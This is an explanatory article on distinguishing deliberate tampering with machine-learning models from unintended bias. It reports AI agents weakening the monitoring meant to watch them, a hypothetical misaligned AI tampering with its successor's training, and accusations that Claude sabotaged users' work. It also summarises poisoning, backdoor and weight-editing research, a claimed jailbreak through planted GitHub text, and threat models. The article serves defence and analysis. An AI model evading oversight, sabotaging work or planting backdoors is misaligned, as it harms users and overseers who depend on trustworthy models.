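# Telling deliberate tampering from unintended bias in machine-learning models

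## What separates a tampered model from a biased one?

A machine-learning model is a computer program that learns from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Banks use these models to screen loan applications, and chatbots are models that learned from enormous amounts of text. Any of them can treat some people or topics worse than others. Someone may have corrupted the model on purpose, the examples may have contained an unfair pattern that nobody chose, or the developer may have wanted the difference.

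Suppose a bank's model rejects 60% of applicants from one district and 40% of applicants from everywhere else. A rival lender with access to the bank's records may have inserted false defaults for people who live there. Alternatively, the records may be genuine, but loan officers spent decades offering that district only short, expensive loans, more of those loans failed, and the model learned to associate the address with default. Or the bank's credit committee may have decided to lend less in the district, and its engineers wrote that decision into the model. The applicant gets the same rejection letter in each case, and an outside tester who can only submit applications and count the answers can hardly tell the cases apart either.

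The cause of a skewed model matters because the remedies differ. If an attacker altered a bank's lending records, the bank has to find the intruder and restore clean records. If the skew comes from the bank's own lopsided lending history, a search of its access logs may turn up nothing. *Tampering* here means deliberately changing a model, its data or its instructions to alter its behaviour, without the approval of those entitled to give it. *Unintended bias* is a systematic difference, which nobody set out to produce, in how a model treats groups or topics. A *developer-chosen slant* is such a difference that the developer put in on purpose, whether or not users know about it.

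### Where a change can enter

The bank trains its model on past loan applications and their outcomes. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that turn an application into an answer, until the answers fit those examples. The finished model may penalise a district without containing any line of code that tells it to. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy report on hidden changes to models, treats this as the main difference from ordinary software. Security tools can flag an altered line of code, but a false training example becomes part of what the model has learned and leaves no obvious trace.

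Chatbots have two more layers, post-training and the system prompt. In post-training, developers use smaller, curated sets of examples and feedback to shape how the model responds. The system prompt is a set of instructions that the model receives before every conversation. Developers can rewrite it in minutes without changing the weights, so old versions are easy to recreate. New York Times reporters did this with Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*, they asked the model 41 political questions under the successive system prompts that xAI had used.

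Security specialists sort threats to all these parts by whether they break confidentiality, integrity or availability. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) defines confidentiality as only authorised parties being able to access the data, algorithm and model, integrity as only authorised parties being able to modify the system, and availability as authorised parties being able to reach it. A thief who copies the bank's applicant files breaks confidentiality, and an attacker who knocks the model offline breaks availability. All tampering, including the rival's false defaults, breaks integrity.

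The rival used data poisoning, which means adding or altering training examples to change what a model learns. It can take fairly few examples. Siva Kumar and colleagues cite an experiment on a medical dataset for predicting doses of the blood thinner warfarin, in which malicious records at a rate of 8% changed the dose by about 75% for half the patients.

A poisoner can aim for a constant effect or for a backdoor, which is planted behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. In one demonstration, researchers built a street-sign classifier that misread stop signs as speed limit signs only when the sign carried a special sticker, which was the trigger. A backdoored loan model might treat the district's residents normally in every test and reject them only when the application also names a certain employer.

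Banerjee and Aarne consider a constant political slant the least worrying kind of planted behaviour, since evaluators can expose it by asking a model many questions on sensitive topics. They are probably right that this would expose the slant, but finding its source is harder. A thousand test applications would show the bank that the district fares worse, without showing whether the cause is false records, old lending practice or the bank's own committee.

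### Two ways to measure the gap

Fairness researchers have standard measures for the difference itself. They use them mostly for protected groups, people who share a trait, such as race or sex, on which the law restricts unequal treatment. A district is not such a group, though its residents may largely belong to one, and the arithmetic is the same. Writing P(A | B) for the share of B that is also A:

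Demographic parity gap = P(approved | elsewhere) − P(approved | district)

Equal opportunity gap = P(approved | qualified, elsewhere) − P(approved | qualified, district)

The demographic parity gap is the difference in approval rates between groups, measured over all applicants. The equal opportunity gap is the same difference measured only over applicants who should be approved, which for a loan means those who would repay it.

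In an example with 100 applicants from the district and 100 from elsewhere, 70 of those from elsewhere are qualified. The model approves 56 of them and 4 of the unqualified, 60 in all. In the district, 50 are qualified, and the model approves 36 of them and 4 of the unqualified, 40 in all. The demographic parity gap is 60% − 40%, or 20 percentage points. The equal opportunity gap is 56/70 − 36/50, or 80% − 72%, which is 8 points. Much of the larger gap comes from the smaller share of qualified applicants in the district. Whether that makes the gap acceptable depends on why fewer applicants there are qualified.

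You can't tell the cause from either number, and the equal opportunity gap also depends on someone's judgment of who was qualified. The model turned down 14 qualified people in the district. If the bank's records wrongly list five of them as bad risks, the district appears to have 45 qualified applicants, and the 36 the model approved make up 80% of them, the same rate as elsewhere. The measured gap falls to zero while the real one stays at 8 points. Deliberate poisoning or unfair record-keeping could have caused the five errors, and in either case an audit that relies on those records will pass the model.

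### The 2019 list of failures

*Failure Modes in Machine Learning*, a paper from Microsoft and Harvard, was an early attempt to classify attacks and accidental failures together, so that engineers, lawyers and policymakers could share a vocabulary. It defines an intentional failure as one caused by "an active adversary attempting to subvert the system", whether to make the system give a wrong result, infer private training data or steal the algorithm. An unintentional failure occurs when a system produces "a formally correct but completely unsafe outcome".

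The intentional list has eleven entries, and for each one Siva Kumar and colleagues record whether the attack violates the traditional technological notion of access and authorisation. They answer "No" for seven:

- perturbation, where the attacker alters a query to get the answer he wants
- poisoning
- model inversion, which recovers private features through careful queries
- membership inference, which reveals whether a given record was in the training data
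- model stealing, which rebuilds a model from its answers
- reprogramming a model for a task its makers never meant it to do
- adversarial examples in the physical world, such as eyewear that defeats face recognition

The four with a "Yes" are a malicious provider recovering a customer's training data, an attacker targeting models as people download them, a malicious provider building in a backdoor, and an attacker exploiting ordinary bugs in the software around a model.

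The "No" for poisoning in the 2019 column seems to conflict with the definition of integrity. Siva Kumar and colleagues classify poisoning as an attack on integrity, which they define as a guarantee that only authorised parties can modify the system. Yet they also say that the poisoner needs no special privileges and commits no access violation; any Twitter user could feed bad conversation to Microsoft's chatbot Tay. Both statements hold only if "authorised" has two meanings. Tay's users had permission to send it messages but not to reshape it. Likewise, a broker who files fake applications through the bank's public website breaks no password but still alters a model that he has no right to alter. Whether a change counts as tampering depends on that right, not on whether there was an access violation, which is what the 2019 column records.

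Several of the "Yes" answers are also less certain than they look. For the malicious provider, Siva Kumar and colleagues add that the contract with the customer may determine whether there is an access problem. They make a similar point about how the law would treat a provider's backdoor.

The unintentional list has six entries:

- reward hacking, where a system earns its stated reward without doing what its designers wanted
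- side effects, where it disrupts its surroundings on the way to a goal
- distributional shift, where conditions differ from those in testing
- natural adversarial examples, unaltered inputs that the system gets wrong
- common corruption, such as noisy or tilted images
- incomplete testing under realistic conditions

Social bias has no entry of its own. The bank's model might count as a case of distributional shift if the training data barely covered the district, or of incomplete testing if nobody compared districts. But a model that accurately reproduces decades of skewed lending, under the same conditions its engineers tested, fits neither category. The general definition would cover it if an unfair outcome counts as unsafe.

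Microsoft later filled this hole, at least for AI agents, which are systems that take actions on a user's behalf. Bryan, Severi and colleagues, in *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, divide failures into security and safety, and list two kinds of bias on the safety side. In "bias amplification", an agent stores a user's prejudices in its memory and later repeats them, or passes them to other agents. In "harms of allocation", an agent favours some users because nobody told it how to set priorities; their example is a scheduling agent that suits staff in the United States and gives colleagues abroad bad working hours. (The seven categories in Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) are all on the security side.)

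The case of the bank's credit committee still does not fit the scheme. Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) gives as an example of a safety failure a system that serves users unequally "without explicit instructions to do so", but the committee gave explicit instructions. There was no security failure either, because the people who changed the model were entitled to change it.

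### Wanted, and authorised

The word "intentional" conflates whether the person who made the change wanted the resulting behaviour with whether they had the authority to make the change. The answers to these two questions can combine in four ways.

| | Authorised change | Unauthorised change |
|---|---|---|
| **Wanted behaviour** | The credit committee has engineers mark the district down (developer-chosen slant) | A rival inserts false defaults for the district's residents (tampering) |
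| **Unwanted behaviour** | Engineers train the model, with full approval, on decades of skewed lending (unintended bias) | An engineer swaps in an older dataset without sign-off, to save time, and the district fares worse (unintended bias, plus a breach of integrity) |

An investigator who finds that the engineer swapped in the older dataset without approval has proof that the engineer broke a rule, but may mistake it for proof that the engineer meant to harm the district.

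Malice does not appear in the table. In February 2025 an xAI employee added an instruction for Grok to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, quotes xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin as saying that the employee thought the change would help and had not asked anyone for confirmation. On that account, the employee tampered with Grok but meant well, so "active adversary" describes him poorly.

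A single change to a model can have both intended and unintended effects. In May 2025 Grok began raising "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to people who had asked about baseball or video games. xAI said an employee had made an "unauthorized modification" directing the chatbot to give a specific response on a political topic. The computer scientist Jen Golbeck told Newsday (2025) that someone had apparently hard-coded the answer and then "made a mistake", so that it came up far more often than intended. If she is right, whoever made the change intended the political answer but not its appearance in conversations about baseball.

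A slant the developer chose is neither tampering nor unintended bias. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic deliberately weakened the help its model Claude Fable 5 gave with cutting-edge AI development, and did not notify users when this happened. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that the company had described the limit in one paragraph of a 319-page safety document and expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Critics called it "secret sabotage". Anthropic apologised and said it would make the limit visible. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) distinguishes silent limits from undisclosed ones, and this one was silent but disclosed. Even if the limit was objectionable, Anthropic intended it and had the authority to build it.

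In November 2026 developers accused Claude of quietly damaging their machine-learning projects. *Anthropic Denies Training Claude to Sabotage Users' Work* (Levytam, 2026) reports that the company denied training it to do so and attributed some of the complaints to overcaution. If Anthropic had trained the model to do damage, the behaviour would be another slant chosen by the developer; if Anthropic is right, it is an unwanted result of authorised training. Neither explanation involves tampering. The evidence for deliberate damage is thin so far. According to Huxiu's *刚刚，A社否认“投毒AI研究* (2026), a Chinese news article, the gap in one experiment shrank to a statistically insignificant 7% after Xinya Du corrected the set-up. The correction weakens that part of the accusation but doesn't explain the other complaints.

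### Authorised by whom?

The table assumes that everyone knows who may approve a change, but that assumption is less safe near the top of a company. WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025) recounts that when a user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation, it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk was displeased and said he would "fix that by morning", and the answer became "low fertility rates". The employee who shielded Musk from criticism in February had also changed Grok's answers to fit what he thought would help Grok. xAI disowned that edit because the employee hadn't asked anyone for approval, whereas Musk owned the company.

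Banerjee and Aarne single out executives as insiders who need particular scrutiny. Executives can often override security controls, pass off unusual access as a business need and influence the reviews meant to catch them. If an executive's wish were enough to authorise a change, nothing an executive did to a model would count as tampering.

xAI's own explanation of the May 2025 incident points to a stricter test. The company said that the change had violated its internal policies and that the existing code review had been no obstacle, because the change had gone around it. By that test rank is no defence, and an owner who skips the review has made an unauthorised change just as a junior engineer would. Banerjee and Aarne's definition of integrity reaches further still: it excludes "secret or unauthorized modifications", so it also covers an executive who has the formal power to approve a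 change but hides it from the board. At the bank, the head of credit might tell an engineer to mark down the district without ever taking the matter to the committee. Whether that is lending policy or tampering depends on what the bank's rules said, before he gave the order, about who had to agree.

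## Who might tamper with a model, and what can they reach?

Whether the bank should suspect its rival depends on what the rival could have done. Security specialists work this out with a threat model, a statement of who might attack, what they want, what they know and what they can reach. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes each threat model by the attacker's position, knowledge and goal, and by how long the effect lasts. A threat model also needs to include the attacker's constraints, meaning whatever limits or deters them.

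The rival lender wants the bank to turn away good customers in one district so that he can sign them himself. He knows that the bank trains its model on its repayment records, and he can write to those records, but he doesn't know how the bank's engineers clean them. He has to keep the false defaults few, or the bank's accountants will notice that loans recorded as defaulted are still being repaid. Without write access, he would have to take out real loans under false names and let them default, which would make every poisoned example expensive. An investigator who learned that he had no write access could nearly rule him out.

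### States, insiders, AI systems and terrorists

Banerjee and Aarne profile four groups that might tamper with the most advanced general-purpose models. They rank the groups using their own judgment rather than incident counts.

States are considered the most likely attackers. A government might want to weaken another country's military systems, gather intelligence or sabotage infrastructure. It can break into a developer's network, recruit an employee, compromise a supplier or trick staff into handing over passwords. The main deterrent is that the victim may trace the attack, which would lead to diplomatic damage, sanctions or retaliation. States also have a limited number of secret software flaws to exploit and may not want to use one up on a chatbot.

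Insiders rank as moderately likely to tamper with a model. Employees already have access to training data and systems, and some may work for a foreign intelligence service, hold strong political views or bear a grudge. The deterrent is criminal prosecution. American espionage law clearly applies when a foreign government is involved. Other cases would probably fall under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but Banerjee and Aarne know of no case testing whether that act covers an employee who corrupts a model using access the company provided.

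Banerjee and Aarne suggest that if a company's models suddenly became far more capable, its chief executive might be tempted to plant a hidden loyalty to himself and use the model to sway policy or public debate. They cite Volkswagen's emissions fraud, Enron and Theranos as precedents for what leaders do when nobody can hold them to account. Junior engineers have less power than executives, but they work more directly with the data and weights and attract less attention.

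A misaligned AI system, one that training has left with goals its developer did not intend, might tamper with the training of its successor to pass those goals on. AI companies already use models to write code and aim to have them do research, so this work could give such a system the access it needs. If caught, it would be retrained or shut down. Banerjee and Aarne think that current models probably lack the intelligence, agency and awareness of their own situation to do this. But in incidents published in 2026, AI agents weakened the monitoring meant to watch them, which suggests that models already have at least some of the necessary ability. Technical skill is not the obstacle either. A Microsoft team credits Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code with discovering on its own, in February 2026, the core idea behind a new way to plant backdoors. That is evidence of what a model can do in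 a research project about backdoors, but not of whether a model would try this against its developer.

Terrorist organisations might want to spread their cause through a model that millions of people use, or to disable an enemy's drones. Banerjee and Aarne rate them as moderately likely to try but less likely than a state to succeed. Small budgets and modest skills would limit most groups to crude poisoning of public datasets. Foreign groups risk military retaliation, while domestic groups risk prosecution.

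Nearly all these deterrents work only if someone establishes that an attack took place. An attacker who can pass off deliberate bias as the result of flawed data has much less to fear, so the groups with the most to lose from exposure have the strongest reason to make their tampering look accidental.

### Why criminals rank low, and whether they should

Banerjee and Aarne leave financially motivated criminals off their list of top threats. Corrupting a model takes skill and pays badly compared with ransomware, data theft or stealing the model. They consider a scheme in which an attacker makes models overly optimistic about certain shares, buys those shares first and profits when traders follow the models' advice. But the attacker could not predict how much the models would move the market and would have to time the purchases correctly, and regulators watch for unusual trades.

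This argument is convincing for a political or social slant, which is hard to sell. It is less convincing for backdoors in agents that can run commands on a user's computer. A hidden command that hands over passwords is ordinary cybercrime carried out through a model, and thieves already attack the software around AI models. *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer* (Kovacs, 2026) describes two malicious releases of a Microsoft package for building AI agents. The releases stole login credentials for Microsoft's cloud and for two services that companies use to build and release software. A thief who doesn't know how to corrupt a model could sell such access to someone who does.

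The report's focus on the most advanced models also affects its ranking. A bank's loan model is much easier to attack, and a dishonest broker or a competing lender could profit from changing it.

### Protesters, propagandists and ordinary users

Some people tamper with models as a protest. In August 2026 TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* described a growing online movement that wants to make future AI systems less useful by feeding them misleading or corrupted material. If these activists only want models to become unreliable, they don't need a precise result, and they gain from publicity that a spy would avoid.

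An activist may put the corrupted text on his own website, but like the broker who files fake applications, he has no right to alter the model. He might reply that the developer copied his text without asking. That may be a fair grievance, and it explains his motive, but he still set out to alter the model.

Propaganda networks, such as the pro-Russian Pravda network, want models to repeat particular claims. They publish the same stories on many websites, which need few human readers as long as crawlers, the programs that collect text for training, visit them. Such a network has no use for a trigger, because it wants the slant to appear for everyone. Its activity is also hard to distinguish from ordinary persuasion, since newspapers publish opinions that may end up in training data too. Showing that the network tampered with a model therefore requires evidence that it was writing for the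 crawlers.

Ordinary users can influence a model through their ratings. Many chatbots have a thumbs-up button, and developers may use the ratings in later training. Banerjee and Aarne describe how a group could prompt a model to give biased answers and then rate them highly, shifting its behaviour without breaking into any system. Thousands of honest users who like being agreed with could push a model in the same direction without planning to. The ratings would be identical in both cases, so a developer would have to look for coordination among the accounts to tell them apart.

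### Text on the public web

Pre-training, the long first stage of training a language model, is the easiest stage to reach because much of the text comes from public web pages. Anyone who can publish a page can try to get it included. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2023 that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text in Wikipedia. That would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a widely used pre-training dataset.

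Researchers had usually assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, which becomes an impractical amount of text as models grow. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether a fixed number of poisoned documents would be enough. They trained 72 language models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the model's adjustable numbers). In the standard runs, they trained each model on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, so the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

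The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, a trigger and then random gibberish. They wanted the finished model to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. They measured this using perplexity, roughly how unpredictable a text is, and counted a rise of more than 50 after the trigger as a success. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200.

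The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, which gives these shares of the training data:

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 poisoned tokens

420,000 ÷ 12 billion ≈ 0.0035% for the 600-million-parameter model

420,000 ÷ 260 billion ≈ 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model

The share of Dolma that Carlini and colleagues thought an attacker could reach through Wikipedia is about 1,700 times the smaller figure. Banerjee and Aarne conclude from the experiment that a few samples may be able to poison models of any size. The flat trend makes this plausible, but their example of a frontier model has five trillion parameters, nearly 400 times as many as the largest model tested.

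Gibberish is also a very easy behaviour to plant. Souly and colleagues chose it because they could measure it during pre-training. A made-up trigger hardly ever occurs in clean text, so the other documents don't train the model out of the response. But the rest of the data works against a constant slant. If an attacker wanted a model to distrust people from one district, every clean page about that district would weaken the effect, and more clean pages might well require more poisoned ones. The 250-document result is therefore weak evidence of how many documents a propaganda network would need.

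Souly and colleagues got a similar result for a less crude behaviour, switching from English to German after a trigger. But further training on clean text gradually weakened that backdoor, and they did not test whether their backdoors would survive realistic post-training.

Zhang (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, did test that, with a far more harmful behaviour. He poisoned the pre-training data of models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, then turned them into agents using only clean post-training. When the trigger appeared, the agent ran the attacker's command on the user's machine. At a poison rate of 0.1%, the attack on the largest model succeeded about 92% of the time, and it still sometimes worked at 0.0005%. In a trillion-token training set, 0.1% would be a billion tokens of poison, about 2,400 times what Souly and colleagues used. If the number of poisoned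 documents matters more than their share of the data here too, poisoning a large model would take much less.

An outsider has little control over what happens to the poisoned documents they publish. Banerjee and Aarne call the approach "spray and pray", since the developer may filter the documents out, not select them, or train on them without the intended effect. They calculate that if a filter catches 99.9% of poisoned documents, an attacker who needs 250 in the training set would have to publish 250,000. This assumes that each document's chance of being caught is independent, but a filter might catch or miss near-identical copies all together.

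The poisoned text is the main trace, and an investigator can search for it if the developer kept the training data. A repeated trigger gives the investigator something to look for, but a slant spread across thousands of plausible articles is much harder to recognise as an attack.

### Did text on GitHub backdoor DeepSeek R1?

Banerjee and Aarne say that attacks through public data are already happening, and cite DeepSeek R1, a Chinese language model, as an example. They say that a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public repositories on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and that DeepSeek trained on the text, which let users bypass the model's safeguards. Their only source is *Poison in the Pipeline* (2025), which Pliny, who claims to have carried out the attack, co-wrote with Figueroa.

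The claim is plausible, because developers train on public code and a few hundred documents can be enough to plant a simple backdoor. But it is true only if the text was in R1's training data and caused R1 to drop its safeguards. DeepSeek released the model's weights without the training data, so outsiders cannot check whether the text was included.

Getting R1 to misbehave does not show why it misbehaved either. The security company HiddenLayer tested R1 with ordinary jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards, and with other manipulations. HiddenLayer's *DeepSht* concludes that R1 was less secure than other modern language models. R1 might therefore have followed Pliny's prompt even if it had never seen the planted text.

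Pliny announced a similar success against Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max at about the same time. The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics* quotes the announcement, in which Pliny says the attack used the model's search tool to bring in text planted on the internet months before. In that case, the text reached Qwen during the conversation, and nobody had to change its weights. Propaganda networks can cause the same confusion, since a chatbot that repeats their claims may have just read them through web search.

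A better test of the R1 claim would be to switch off web search, compare the supposed trigger with similar phrases, as Souly and colleagues did for their own backdoors, and try the trigger on a comparable model from before the text went online. If only R1 responded, and only to the exact trigger, the training explanation would be much stronger. Without these comparisons, the case is an attacker's own account of his success, and Banerjee and Aarne state it with too much confidence.

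### Post-training data

Post-training data is mostly private, so an attacker usually needs inside access. Souly and colleagues point out that developers often get examples from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate, but that researchers have studied this route less. Attackers without inside access can influence the data mainly through user ratings.

An insider can target an attack much more precisely than someone publishing web pages, because they can study the developer's filters and write examples that will pass. Banerjee and Aarne also suspect that companies check this data less strictly because they expect attacks to come from the open web.

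A small number of poisoned examples can also change a model that has already been trained. Souly and colleagues trained an existing model with 8 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the researchers increased the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. They also cite an experiment by Alexander Wan and colleagues that more closely resembles bias, in which about 100 poisoned examples were enough to make a model treat arbitrary words and phrases as negative. Such a phrase could be the name of a district or a protected group.

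The simplest poisoning attacks leave the trigger in plain text, where a reviewer can find it. Banerjee and Aarne describe two newer methods that avoid this. In Phantom Transfer, a language model acting as a reviewer failed to remove the poisoned examples even after the researchers told it exactly how the attack worked and what behaviour to expect. In Inductive Backdoors, neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour has to appear in the data, because the trained model infers both from related examples. An investigator could therefore have the complete dataset and find nothing wrong with it.

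### Weights

Developers save copies of a model's weights, called checkpoints, during and after training. Anyone who can write to that storage could replace a genuine checkpoint with a poisoned one trained elsewhere. Banerjee and Aarne take these swaps seriously and recommend signed checkpoints as a defence. They worry less about direct edits to the weights. The edits they consider, setting weights to zero or adding random noise, leave obvious signs and can make the model measurably worse.

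Microsoft research from November 2026 makes direct edits look more dangerous. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues present Lazarus, a technique that plants a backdoor without retraining by editing fewer than ten neurons, the small computing units inside a model. In a model with 8 billion parameters, they changed seven neurons out of more than 12,000. The model then produced the attacker's command in at least 98.8% of test runs that contained the trigger and in none of the harmless runs.

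The Lazarus paper calls two larger models "equally vulnerable", but its figures are less uniform. For one version of the method on a model with 27 billion parameters, the success rate was 51% when the edit was tuned on 23 examples and 83.7% when it was tuned on about 2,400. Lazarus also forces a short, fixed output after a trigger, which suits a computer command better than a constant slant in tone or judgment.

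The attacker needs permission to change the model's stored weights. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that an attacker could get this permission through a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system, and that Microsoft has not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack. The edited model behaves normally in standard safety tests, so they don't show the drop in performance that would reveal a cruder edit.

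Banerjee and Aarne are right that an edit leaves evidence in the weights, provided someone kept the original checkpoint and knows that it is genuine. Lazarus makes large changes in a few places, whereas ordinary further training changes many weights slightly, so a comparison with the original reveals the edit. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) adds that advanced AI agents can identify such edits. Without the original, the agents that Zeng and colleagues tested flagged 91.4% of edited checkpoints but also 9.7% of clean ones. If 10 of 10,000 checkpoints contained an edit, the agents would flag about 9 of them along with some 970 clean ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real.

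### Training infrastructure

Training infrastructure includes the computers that run the training, the code that controls them and the accounts used to access them. An attacker who controls it may be able to reach both the data and the weights. Insiders have the easiest access. In 2024, TikTok's owner, ByteDance, dismissed an intern for interfering with model training. Outsiders need stolen credentials like those the poisoned Microsoft package collected. Kovacs describes a theft of credentials, not an attack on a model, but a company that stored checkpoints in the affected cloud account could have lost control over who could replace them.

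Infrastructure access also makes other attacks easier. Banerjee and Aarne warn that an intruder could replace the training-data filter with a less accurate one, or corrupt the examples from which the filter learns. Either change would give poisoned data he had published on the web a better chance of getting through. How precisely he can steer the model depends on which system he controls. He would have almost complete control over the model if he could replace a checkpoint, but little influence over the views it expresses if he could only slow down training.

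The traces resemble those of an ordinary computer intrusion, such as logins at odd hours, altered code and unexpected file transfers. They are often easier to interpret than anything in the model, unless the attacker could also delete the logs.

### Copies that other people download

Many organisations download a model from a public hub, a website where developers share weights, instead of training their own. Anyone can alter an open model and upload the result under a trustworthy-looking name. The attacker has complete control over this version and can poison the data, edit the weights or do both, but people have to choose to download it.

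Tampering may spread beyond the first copy of a model. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026), a paper on planted behaviour in agents, describes how users combine corrupted add-ons with other models and upload the results. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) cites research showing that a backdoor can survive when someone adapts the model to a new task. According to *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a developer who uses a poisoned dataset in post-training or builds on a poisoned checkpoint can end up with a coding agent that runs an attacker's code.

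Hubs scan uploads for malicious software, but *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) points out that the scanners only look for code that runs when a user opens the file. They cannot detect what a model has learned to do later. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) warns that testing the model may not help either.

The best evidence is the difference between the copy and the original. The account that uploaded the copy is weaker evidence, since its owner may have unknowingly built on somebody else's corrupted model. If the bank had downloaded such a model, its own access logs could contain no sign of the tampering with the weights.

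### The system prompt

Employees with access to the system prompt could make both unauthorised edits to Grok. An outsider would have to break into the developer's systems or obtain an employee's login to do the same.

The system prompt gives an attacker more direct control than any kind of training data, because he can write down what he wants. The model may still apply the instruction too widely, as Grok apparently did with South African politics. If the company keeps old versions of the prompt, an investigator can read the exact edit, find out who made it, and run the model with and without it.

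Banerjee and Aarne mention that an attacker could plant a backdoor during training and later put its trigger in the system prompt. This combination would be harder to spot, because someone reading the prompt might see only an odd phrase, and someone testing the weights without that phrase would see the model behave normally.

### Who can reach what

In the table, "open" means that the actor needs no special access, and "job" means that the actor's ordinary work may provide the access needed. "Break-in" includes hacking, stolen credentials and recruited employees. The entries show what a typical member of each group could do, not how likely an attack is.

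| Actor | Public web data | Post-training data | Weights | Training infrastructure | Redistributed copies | System prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **States** | Open | Ratings or break-in | Break-in | Break-in | Open | Break-in |
| **Employees** | Open | Job | Job | Job | Open | Job |
| **Executives** | Open | Job, or an order to staff | An order to staff | An order to staff | Open | Job, or an order to staff |
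| **Misaligned AI systems** | If they have internet access | If they prepare the data | If they can write to storage | If they work on training code | If they have internet access | If they can edit it |
| **Terrorist groups** | Open | Ratings | Unlikely | Unlikely | Open | Unlikely |
| **Criminals** | Open | Ratings or break-in | Break-in | Break-in | Open | Break-in |
| **Activists** | Open | Ratings | Unlikely | Unlikely | Open | Unlikely |
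| **Propaganda networks** | Open | Ratings | Unlikely | Unlikely | Open | Unlikely |
| **Ordinary users** | Open | Ratings | Unlikely | Unlikely | Open | Unlikely |

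## How does a model become biased when nobody means it to?

A model can end up treating a district worse without any of these actors tampering with it. In *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, Suresh and Guttag (2019) follow a model from the events behind its data to the decisions people make with it, and identify where bias can enter. The US standards agency NIST divides the causes differently. The evidence an investigator can expect to find depends on how the bias entered.

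### From old records to new decisions

*Historical bias* means that the data accurately record an unequal world, as with the bank's decades of worse loans in the district. *ECHO* (2025), a paper on anticipating harm from AI, points out that this bias remains even in flawlessly sampled data. An investigator would find the gap in records from before the bank had a model, across many branches and loan officers, and the paper files would match the database. A rival's false defaults would probably have no matching paper files.

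*Representation bias* arises when a group has too few examples. *Rolling in the deep of cognitive and AI biases* (2024) describes a smile detector whose training data include too few Asian people. An investigator can check for this by counting each group's examples. If the bank had 40,000 past loans but only 90 from the district, the model would have little data to learn from there. It would probably approve some bad risks and reject some good ones. Adding genuine loans from the district should shrink the gap.

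*Measurement bias* comes from using a stand-in for something that developers can't observe directly. Suresh and Guttag give the examples of arrests as a stand-in for crime and prescriptions of pain medication as a stand-in for pain. If police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily, they will make more arrests there even if its crime rate is ordinary. An investigator can find the stand-in in the training code, because it is the column that the model has to predict, and compare it with a better measure for each group.

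*Aggregation bias* comes from fitting one model to groups that differ. HbA1c, a blood measure that doctors use to monitor diabetes, varies in complex ways between ethnic groups, so a single formula may misjudge some groups. This can happen even if every record is correct and every group has plenty of examples. An investigator can test for it by fitting a separate model to each group and seeing whether the errors fall. *Bias in Automated Speaker Recognition* (2022) lists a related problem, learning bias, in which modelling choices widen a gap in performance between groups. For example, an engineer who picks the version with the best overall accuracy may pick one that does slightly better for the majority and much worse for everyone else. If the company kept the rejected versions, an investigator can check whether this happened.

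Chatbots can also pick up bias from the people who rate their answers in post-training. If a company hires all its raters in one city, the model may learn what people there find polite or politically reasonable, even if every rater answers honestly. An investigator can check whether raters from different backgrounds disagreed about the same answers, and whether the model favors the answers the larger group preferred, but only if the developer recorded who rated each answer.

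*Deployment bias* appears when people use a model in a setting it was not built for. *ECHO* mentions a common version, in which a tool meant to assist people ends up operating without them. Suppose the bank built its model to sort applications for a loan officer who knew the district and often overruled the model. A manager then lets the model reject applicants automatically. The weights stay the same, but the district's rejection rate jumps on the day of the switch. The evidence is in the bank's procedures, so examining the model alone would miss it.

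### A health score that predicted cost

The best-known case of a bad stand-in involves a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found that it underestimated how sick Black patients were. At the hospital studied, patients above the 97th percentile of the risk score qualified automatically, and doctors decided whether those between the 55th and 97th percentiles qualified.

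The researchers compared 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. They had the algorithm's inputs, its scores and the quantity it predicted, which outsiders rarely get to see, and they could link all of this to medical records. They then asked whether Black and White patients with the same score were equally sick. Writing E[A | B] for the average of A among people with B, an unbiased score would satisfy:

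E[illness | score, Black] = E[illness | score, White]

It did not. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8.

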